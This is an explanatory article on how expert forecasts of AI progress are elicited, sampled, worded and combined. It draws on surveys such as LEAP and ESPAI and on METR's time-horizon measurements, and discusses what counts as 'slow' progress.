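# Expert forecasts of AI progress: how they are elicited, and how a consensus on slow progress is established and tested

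## What a forecast of AI progress says, and what counts as slow

Forecasts of AI progress estimate what AI systems will be able to do by some future date, or how much they will have changed work and daily life by then. Researchers collect them through surveys of AI specialists, standing panels, tournaments and public prediction websites. The combined answers have usually pointed to slower progress than the heads of leading AI companies predict. Whether those answers amount to an expert consensus, and whether that consensus should be taken as a starting point, depends on whom the researchers asked, how they worded the questions and how they combined the answers. It also depends on what "slow" means, since people in this debate use the word in at least three ways.

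### Reading a forecast

A credence is the probability a person actually assigns to a claim, which may differ from what they want to be true or say in public. One number is enough for a yes-or-no event. For a quantity, such as a percentage or a year, forecasters usually give quantiles, which are values they think the outcome will be below with a stated probability.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The typical answers were 9% for the 25% quantile, 18% for the 50% quantile and 28% for the 75% quantile. Someone who gives those answers thinks there is a 25% chance that the share will be below 9%, a 50% chance that it will be below 18% and a 75% chance that it will be below 28%. The group's median forecast, which is the figure that usually makes the headlines, is the middle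 value when all the experts' answers for the 50% quantile are put in order.

The range from 9% to 28% reflects how unsure a typical expert was. The experts also disagreed with each other, with a quarter giving a middle value of 9% or less and a quarter giving 30% or more. The two ranges are nearly the same here, but they can differ. A panel of unsure experts can produce the same median as a panel of confident experts who disagree.

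A forecast also needs a date and resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for judging whether it was right. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected "something that we could sort of reasonably call AGI" in perhaps five to ten years. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is loosely AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.) Nobody can score that forecast, because an admirer and a critic could disagree in 2032 about whether the same system was AGI. LEAP's question about driverless taxis is much more useful because it can be scored. It covers the share of US ride-hailing trips in vehicles at or above a named level of autonomy, with data cut-offs at the start of 2028 and 2031. The organisers will take the answer from companies' financial reports, or from at least three outside experts if the reports are not enough.

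A forecast can mislead when it is quoted without its conditions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming that this happens at all, the experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they treat medians from many people as one person's answers, but "experts say 2050" ignores the 20%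 chance that the condition is never met.

### Who collects the forecasts

The research group AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which surveyed respondents in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its best-known milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than humans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review, reports that the median date for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round.

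The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed LEAP, a newer panel, roughly monthly since June 2025. The first three rounds drew on 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, with 60 superforecasters (people selected for very high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) and 1,400 members of the public for comparison. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts spent months in structured deliberation, but Sarma and colleagues note that the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI afterwards.

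Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction. Its median forecast for the arrival of AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, though its criteria for AGI are less demanding than many definitions. The AI Futures Project is a small team that publishes its own forecasts and scenarios. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* identifies it as the group behind *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario of very fast progress. In November 2026 the team released another update, which the blogger thezvi describes in *Quickly, There's No Time* as a move towards shorter timelines.

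### Two yardsticks

Many recent forecasts concern the time horizon, a measure the evaluation nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time skilled humans need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks averages the times of those who succeed. It runs an AI agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

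The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time. For a task that takes a human *t*, the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. An 80% success rate needs (*t*/*h*)^*b* to equal one quarter, so the 80% horizon is always below the 50% one, and far below it when *b* is small. A horizon therefore means little unless its success rate is given. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% for that model and 27 minutes at 80%, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.6.

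A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people; agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The even chance of success applies to tasks of that length as a group, not to each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks are tidy, a program can score them, and the human times are for people new to the project.

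*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the 50% figure from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. In May an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, and METR warned that measurements above that level are unreliable with its existing tasks. Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that the tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80%. He was right about the headroom, since the same model's 80% figure was 3 hours 6 minutes.

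METR has since published harder evaluations, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand account, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks, continued exponential gains in some capabilities, and weaker performance where the work calls for judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

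FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems that might each take a PhD student several days, and a system's score is the percentage it solves. The best AI system scored 19% when LEAP first used the benchmark in 2025, and the median expert expected a score of 75% by the end of 2030. LEAP's organisers call the benchmark saturated once a system solves 90% of the problems in its first three tiers, and 23% of the experts gave a middle value at least that high for 2030.

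### Three meanings of "slow"

Sometimes "slow" describes a future in which AI is only modestly capable. LEAP's panellists divided 100% between three sketches of 2030, which the organisers called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Strictly, they were forecasting which sketch the panel itself will choose in December 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves a hard problem. The average expert gave the slow sketch 28%, the moderate one 49% and the rapid one 23%. By this test, the panel's forecast was not especially slow, since it gave 72% to futures with more capable AI.

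More often, people call a forecast slow when its date is later than the dates company leaders give. Murphy and colleagues report that these leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, so a conditional median of 2050 is slow by more than two decades. The comparison is loose because the leaders rarely define their terms as strictly as LEAP does.

"Slow" can also mean a rate below the current trend, in which case the label depends on which trend is used. METR's original paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little over threefold a year. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, which is eightfold a year. A forecaster who assumed seven months in early 2025 was extending the trend, but one who assumes it today is predicting a slowdown. The pace may still be changing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a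 la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

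Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the trend is misleading because horizons on real work are shorter than on benchmarks and grow more slowly than extrapolations predict. He has good evidence that they are shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which puts the 50% horizon at a few hours rather than sixteen. He is less convincing about slower growth, because the same success rate was 23% in March and his own comparison at 80% success covers only June to October.

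A forecast can be fast in one of these senses and slow in another. Suppose someone is 90% sure that LEAP's rapid scenario, in which AI can surpass the best human minds, will fit the world at the end of 2030, and just as sure that it won't fit before then. That forecast is fast by the future it describes but slow by date, because the end of 2030 falls after the leaders' whole window.

LEAP provides a real, less extreme case. In spring 2026 its median expert gave even odds that the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. That takes about 2.4 doublings, which would be complete by autumn 2027 at seven months each, or by early 2027 at four months each, so the forecast rate of growth is very slow. Naam's complaint about messy real work does not justify this rate, because the question concerned METR's tidy tasks. Yet if we ignore how much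 messier freelance jobs are, a system that completes a full day's software task four times out of five is beyond LEAP's slow scenario, in which AI handles roughly half of eight-hour freelance software jobs.

### Slow capability and slow spread

LEAP's three sketches describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. The work-hours question is about use, so an expert could expect AI to be able to help with almost any office task in 2030 and still answer 18%. Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasters tend to conflate. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then firms put it into widely used products. Later still, it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

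How long the gaps last is disputed. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, with more than half the population using AI in some countries and probably under a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But user counts measure access, and factories that had access to electricity were still slow to gain from it. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might speed its own deployment, in which case past lags would be a poor guide.

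In the 2023 ESPAI, the median forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is not an estimate of how long AI will take to spread, because the later milestone requires only that every occupation *could* be fully automated. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date partly by the need for economic deployment, but elsewhere they cite the same gap as an effect of wording.

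## Choosing whom to ask

Survey organisers first choose a population, meaning everyone whose views they want to know. They then build a sampling frame, the list of people they can invite. Most people on the list usually don't reply, so the published result comes from a much smaller group.

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed AI experts in the United States. Nobody keeps a register of AI experts, so Pew listed authors and presenters from 21 AI-related conferences held in 2023 or 2024, and 1,013 of them completed the survey. This method excluded engineers who build AI systems but never appear at conferences. Pew weights its polls of the public to match the US population, but no such benchmark exists for AI experts, so it left their answers unweighted, and the results represent only the people who replied.

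### What each group knows

Conference authors are the usual choice because their names are public and anyone can check the list. They understand the technology, but a specialist in medical imaging may know little about the newest chatbots, and less about how quickly firms will buy them. Few conference authors have studied AI's long-term future. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, only 10.3% of respondents to the 2023 ESPAI said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

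Staff at frontier companies, the few firms that build the most capable systems, work with models before the public sees them. An outsider may therefore be forecasting an advance that has already happened. But these staff have money and careers at stake, and it is hard to get them to reply.

Economists have studied how earlier technologies spread, so their views are more informative about jobs and productivity than about mathematics benchmarks. Policy researchers follow AI across several fields, but the views a survey finds among them depend largely on which think tanks are chosen. LEAP's policy group includes staff from Brookings and RAND, as well as from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

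Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, though mostly on subjects other than AI, and they try hard. Of the 67 whom LEAP's organisers invited, 60 took part, and they spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts and 29 for the public.

Members of the public usually know least about the technology, but their choices help determine how fast it spreads. LEAP's public sample expected less progress than its experts, with a median forecast of 50% on FrontierMath by 2030, compared with the experts' 75%. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Murphy and colleagues matched 832 of these people to their record on 24 earlier forecasting questions and compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half. Across 68 forecasts about AI, the more accurate half expected less progress in 28% and more in 22%, and the two halves were indistinguishable in the rest. These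 were unusual members of the public, though, since most had already stuck with earlier, fairly demanding projects run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

### How LEAP recruited its experts

LEAP's organisers wanted to survey the experts whom "policymakers would be most inclined to consult". That makes sense for a survey meant to inform policy, but it favours prominent people, who don't always know the latest systems best.

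The organisers built a separate list for each of four groups. For computer scientists, they took the 200 most-cited authors in AI, another 100 highly cited authors in early or mid-career, and the lead authors on the best-reviewed papers at two large machine-learning conferences. They drew the economists from citation rankings and a standing panel of prominent US economists. For industry, they looked up the core contributors to leading AI models and sampled staff at well-funded AI companies. For policy, they invited researchers at institutions that lead the debate on AI.

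These initial frames produced too few respondents, so the organisers expanded them:

| Group | Initial frame | Full frame | Participants | Participants as share of full frame | Panel by current job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |
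| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% | 339 |

The industry list almost tripled and still yielded the fewest participants.

The paper's abstract gives the panel as 339 experts, but the participants in the recruitment table add up to 280. The two counts also group people differently. The table sorts them by the list on which the organisers found them, while the larger count sorts them by current job, so a well-cited academic who has moved to an AI company changes group. This explains some of the differences in group size, but not the 59 extra people in the total. They are most likely referrals, though this is a guess. Invited experts recommended 172 further people, who may not appear in the table. The organisers required referred experts to fit one of the existing categories or to have enough citations, and this rule excluded only seven of those who enrolled.

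### What reweighting can repair

The people who responded to LEAP differed from the full list of invitees in two ways that could matter. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. The share with ties to effective altruism, on a deliberately broad definition, was 14% among invitees and 28% among respondents. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

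Murphy and colleagues corrected for this with raking, a standard method in opinion polling. The analyst adjusts each respondent's weight so that the sample matches the target population on one characteristic, such as gender. Adjusting for the next characteristic slightly upsets the first match, so the analyst repeats the whole list until the weights settle. LEAP's list included age, experience, education, continent, ties to effective altruism and employment at a top lab. The organisers also gave each of the four expert groups a quarter of the total weight.

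Raking raised lab employees' share of the weight from 8% to 16%. Each of them therefore counts double on average, and everyone else counts about 0.91 (84 divided by 92). One lab employee has roughly the influence of 2.2 other experts.

How much the makeup of a panel changes a result depends on how far the groups disagree. Suppose industry respondents give an event a 50% chance and everyone else gives it 20%. If industry respondents make up 10% of the panel, the average is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 23%. If they make up 30%, it is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20 = 29%. The difference between the two averages is the change in industry's share multiplied by the gap between the groups, here 0.2 × 30 = 6 percentage points. The median is 20% in both cases, because most of the panel says 20%.

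Reweighting had little effect on LEAP's forecasts and left the headline results unchanged. This is unsurprising, since LEAP mostly reports medians and its four groups gave similar answers. In each of the first three survey rounds, the median change across questions was zero. The largest changes on any single forecast were a fall of 0.38 standard deviations and a rise of 0.28, where the standard deviation measures the spread of the experts' answers.

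This is good evidence that the surplus of effective altruists did not drive LEAP's results, but weaker evidence about the missing lab employees. Raking gives more weight to those who replied, but it can't show what the others would have said, and engineers with time for a monthly survey may think differently from their busier colleagues. The industry category is also very mixed. Only 20 of its 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so those 20 could hold quite different views even if the industry median looks ordinary.

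### ESPAI and the people who don't reply

AI Impacts takes a simpler approach with ESPAI and invites everyone it can reach from a public list. In 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published in at least one of six leading AI venues, up from two venues the year before. It received 2,778 responses, or about 15%. The 2024 round reportedly went to 19,874 researchers and drew 2,052 replies (about 10%), of which AI Impacts analysed 1,580. Researchers at frontier companies probably made up too small a share of the respondents.

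Critics have called the survey's 15% response rate too low. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that this rate is normal or better for this kind of work. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% but predicted only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a 4% response rate.

Grace is right that the response rate isn't unusual, but the results can still be heavily biased. The error in an average equals the share of people who didn't reply multiplied by the difference between their average view and that of the respondents. If respondents give an event a 50% chance on average and everyone else would have said 40%, a 15% response rate produces an error of 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 points. Raising the rate to 26% only reduces the error to 7.4 points. Knowing whether the two groups differ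 is much more useful.

AI Impacts has tried to find out whether its respondents are a biased sample, mostly because critics suspect that people worried about human extinction are keener to take part. Its invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it pays respondents about $50 each so that people with little interest in the subject have a reason to answer. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. Even if the least worried 5% had dropped out and another 5% had skipped the second of these questions, the median estimate of the risk would still have been 5%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines. This last check is the most convincing, since people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely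 to answer a survey because they feel strongly about it.

The organisers also looked up details of many people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the population, so the effect is small. People who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI earlier, so including more of them would probably have made the survey's dates somewhat earlier. The 2016 round may instead have produced dates that were too early. Murphy and colleagues note that its respondents had less experience and fewer citations than the researchers who didn't reply, and that these traits were associated with more optimistic views about the timing of HLMI.

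Most of these checks concern extinction, so they support ESPAI's risk figures much more than its forecast dates. None of them settles whether the survey misses researchers at frontier companies who have much shorter timelines.

Another objection is that AI researchers have no sound technical basis for predicting AI's future. Grace largely accepts this and sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She argues that policymakers have to bet on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than unstated ones. Her argument supports running the survey, but not treating its median date as a precise prediction.

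### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Forecasts can differ widely between groups. In *The AI expectations gap*, a survey Anthropic published in October 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The samples of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults were too large for chance to explain the 52-point gap. A brief shift in the public mood can't explain it either, because a second poll of adults in September put their figure at 44%, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

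Anthropic's staff also expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while US workers said 28%. Differences in occupation and AI use explain part of this gap. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* gives 33% for Americans in computing, engineering and science, and 40% for those among them who use AI regularly, which is still 35 points below Anthropic's staff. But each person was forecasting the future of their own job, and work at an AI company may really be easier to automate. The Nobel question is a fairer comparison because both groups were judging the same event.

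The two groups agreed much more closely about the present. About a quarter of each thought that current AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a skilled professional. Nine in ten staff expected this by 2027, compared with 38% of adults. The groups therefore disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve, which counts against the idea that staff are more optimistic simply because they have seen secret models. Staff may still have learned something from watching several generations of models improve up close. They also work for a company that sells AI, and the survey can't separate the two influences.

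The organisers also treated the groups differently. The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) explains that the adults came from an opt-in online panel, and that the organisers weighted the adults' answers to match the population but did not weight the staff's. Adults could answer "don't know", whereas staff could only skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left them out. If that range holds for the Nobel question, only about 31% to 34% of all the adults surveyed said that AI would manage such a discovery by 2030.

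This large gap is compatible with LEAP's finding that its expert groups mostly agree. LEAP compared several kinds of expert, while Anthropic compared the public with the staff of one frontier company, and LEAP had trouble recruiting staff from such companies.

### Signs of a bad sample

A vague sampling frame is the easiest problem to spot. If the organisers say only that they asked "experts", nobody else can reconstruct the list of people invited or work out who was missing from it. Spreading a survey link through social media is worse, because without a list of invitees nobody can calculate a response rate.

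An invitation that reveals the organisers' concerns will attract people who share them. Uneven response rates are another sign that the sample may be skewed, especially when the groups that rarely reply are likely to hold different views. LEAP is a mild case, with response rates of 3.5% for industry and 10.9% for policy.

Very large weights make the result depend heavily on a few people. Suppose three members of a panel of 300 work at frontier companies, and the analyst weights them up to a fifth of the total. Each then counts about 25 times as much as any other member. A standard formula for the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives about 65, so the panel's average is roughly as precise as one from 65 equally weighted people.

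Surveys can also lose people after they reply, either because they drop out of later rounds or because the analysis excludes them. In LEAP, the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, then by only 4% before the third. AI Impacts criticised O'Donovan and colleagues for apparently excluding 20% of completed surveys. If the reported figures for the 2024 ESPAI are right, its own analysis left out 23% of replies, and readers need to know why those replies were excluded.

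A survey that reports only one combined figure may hide disagreement between groups of respondents. For forecasts of AI progress, the most useful breakdown would separate frontier-company staff from everyone else and give the number of people in each group.

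## Writing the questions

Even a well-chosen panel will give misleading answers to a badly worded question. A complete forecasting question has an outcome, a date, an answer format, background data and resolution criteria. In the spring of 2026, for example, LEAP asked panellists for the longest time horizon, in hours, that any AI system would have reached at 80% success by the end of 2026. The background data included the record when the survey opened, which was 1.5 hours, and METR's benchmark will determine the result.

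### Defining the outcome

Besides HLMI, ESPAI asks when each of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, will become feasible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not the lab chooses to. Without that definition, one respondent might give the year of the first demonstration and another the year of the first product. The HLMI question similarly excludes any aspect of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

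Adding one word to a question can change the event being forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" that people can do now. The word "almost" lets machines fail at the few hardest tasks, which could take decades longer than the rest. AI Impacts explains in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that much of Zhang's data can't be compared directly with ESPAI's because of changes like this.

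A definition can also change after the survey, when someone summarises the results. LEAP's AGI question set the threshold at the 90th-percentile professional. In a footnote to its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute instead describes a system that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher threshold.

Background data can go out of date while a survey is running. LEAP's question about time horizons was open from 20 April to 11 May. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes, about double the record when the question opened. The median expert forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, which combines answers from experts who could have seen that result and experts who couldn't.

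Organisers can catch some problems in advance. AI Impacts asks trial respondents to say aloud what they think each question means as they answer it. It also gives different wordings to randomly chosen groups, so a large difference in answers must come from the wording.

### Years or probabilities

A forecaster can express the same belief as the probability of HLMI by a given year or as the year by which HLMI has a given probability. Half of ESPAI's respondents see fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give a probability for each. The other half see fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and give the number of years until HLMI reaches each one. Each person keeps the same format throughout to limit confusion.

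In 2023 the question format made a large difference. The fixed-years group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, or by about 2057, while the fixed-probabilities group gave the same chance within 17 years, or by about 2040. The headline date of 2047 combines the two. The fixed-years format also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

Some of the difference could come from the analysis. People in the fixed-probabilities group state their 50% year outright, but analysts usually have to infer it for the fixed-years group. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 70% within 50. A straight line between the last two answers crosses 50% at 35 years. A gamma distribution, the curve Grace and colleagues fit to each person's answers, crosses it at about 33 years. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that this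 inference requires judgement.

In this example, though, the choice of curve changes the answer by only two years. The figures respondents see probably matter more. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may think 50 years is a reasonable time to wait, while someone who has to name a year for a 10% chance must first imagine how early HLMI could arrive. This explanation is a guess, since Grace and colleagues measure the effect but don't explain it.

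The format can matter far more for very small probabilities. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of LEAP, gives an example in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). In an earlier survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. The median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of rare events such as death by lightning. These respondents were members of the public, and AI Impacts doubts that the researchers it surveys make the same mistake. It argues that someone who meant one in a million would probably round to 0% or 1%, not 5%. That seems right, and most questions about AI progress concern much more likely events anyway.

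### Tasks and occupations

The largest known effect of wording on a date for advanced AI comes from two ESPAI questions that look almost equivalent. One is about HLMI and covers every task, while the other is about full automation of labour and covers every occupation. If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. But respondents consistently put it decades later.

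The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest round. Each date is the year by which respondents collectively gave the milestone a 50% chance of being reached. The last column is the wait for full automation divided by the wait for HLMI, both counted from the survey year.

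| Survey round | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap between the two forecasts has nearly halved since 2022 because respondents now expect both milestones sooner. They still think full automation is about four times as far away as HLMI, which suggests they aren't starting to treat the two questions alike.

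One explanation is that respondents don't see an occupation as a collection of tasks. A job also involves deciding which tasks need doing and fitting them together, and respondents might not count that as a task. LEAP's lead author, Murphy, wrote in reply to Bouchard that people can reasonably dispute whether the two are equivalent. If this explanation is right, some of the gap reflects a real difference in meaning.

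Another difference is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". A respondent who fears a major war might therefore give a later date for full automation. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not all. Suppose respondents would give full automation a 90% chance by 2116 if nothing disrupted science. To lower that to 50%, they would have to expect about a 44% chance of a disruption that permanently stops progress, since 0.9 × (1 − 0.44) is about 0.5.

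The order of the questions may matter more. Before the question about full automation, respondents forecast when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated, and forecast a date for that too. They therefore reach the full automation question with a job in mind that they think is very hard to automate. Respondents to the HLMI question get no such prompt, and may picture typical tasks instead of the hardest ones. If so, the later date given for full automation could be the more careful forecast.

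ESPAI also contains some evidence for the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extrapolating at that rate gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for HLMI in the same survey and far from the 93 years for full automation. But the calculation assumes that the last stretch is no harder than the earlier ones, and the question about the final occupation makes respondents think of that last stretch.

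Slow adoption by firms shouldn't explain the gap, since both questions are only about feasibility. But some respondents may have read full automation as requiring adoption, as Sarma and colleagues do, and the survey can't show how many did.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, and Portfolio reports that the cause was still unclear in the 2024 round. To help find it, AI Impacts could run an experiment that changes one difference at a time, for example by asking one group about HLMI immediately after the question on the last occupation. Until then, anyone who quotes only 2042 or only 2098 as the view of AI researchers is also choosing which wording to rely on. Changes between rounds in the answers to the same wording are easier to interpret, and both dates have moved earlier in each of the last two rounds.

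### LEAP's three scenarios

The overall pace of AI progress is hard to define precisely enough to score a forecast of it. LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025, tried to avoid this problem by asking which of its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios would seem the best match at the end of 2030. In these scenarios, a capability generally counts as achieved if a system is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than a professional's 2025 pay for the same working time.

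In the slow scenario, AI completes about half of eight-hour freelance software jobs, writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, and plans and books a family's week-long holiday. It writes respectable short stories, but its novels need heavy rewriting. Robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though they are slower than most people and occasionally need help.

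In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes every human software engineer. It does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The moderate scenario lies between the slow and rapid ones.

Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario was very ambitious, describing it as "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Panellists who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario that matched their view. Bouchard was also worried about anchoring, the tendency of people's answers to shift towards something they have just seen. If the organisers call an ambitious future "slow", panellists may treat it as the least that could happen.

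Her best example was household robots. The Metaculus community, which often expects fast progress, did not expect a reliable and general household robot until mid-2032. The comparison is loose, because LEAP's slow scenario requires robots to do only a few chores in some homes. But LEAP's general rule about professional reliability is hard to reconcile with a robot that needs occasional help, so panellists may have imagined quite different machines.

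The rest of the slow scenario now looks less ambitious than it did to Bouchard in 2025. Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour time horizon suggests that AI will soon be able to complete half of all eight-hour freelance software jobs, even though freelance work is messier than METR's tasks. Murphy told Bouchard that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. This is also a problem for the survey, because people who disagree this much about the present may mean different things by the same forecast.

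Murphy mainly replied that panellists were choosing the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. The instructions allowed for progress that might be slow in some areas and fast in others, and panellists had to choose the closest fit overall. He also argued that more scenarios would have made a long survey longer, and that other LEAP questions allow for very little progress. The best-match argument answers the complaint that pessimists had no suitable scenario to choose, but not the worry about anchoring, because a panellist can understand "best match" and still be influenced by the labels.

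Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, offered a different defence. He argued that the average answer for the slow scenario was only 28%, so most panellists apparently did not consider it hard to exceed. Bouchard replied that if the figure had been 95%, someone could have argued just as easily that panellists had not been swayed by the labels. She is right that answers to one version of a question can't show whether its wording biased them. The institute would need to give some panellists a different lowest scenario, such as no significant improvement since 2025, and compare the answers.

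### Shares reported as probabilities

A second, more serious fault in the scenario question was that LEAP asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average answers of 28% for slow, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid are therefore predicted vote shares, but Murphy and colleagues first reported them as the scenarios' probabilities.

An expected share of votes can be very different from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, however confident they are in that estimate.

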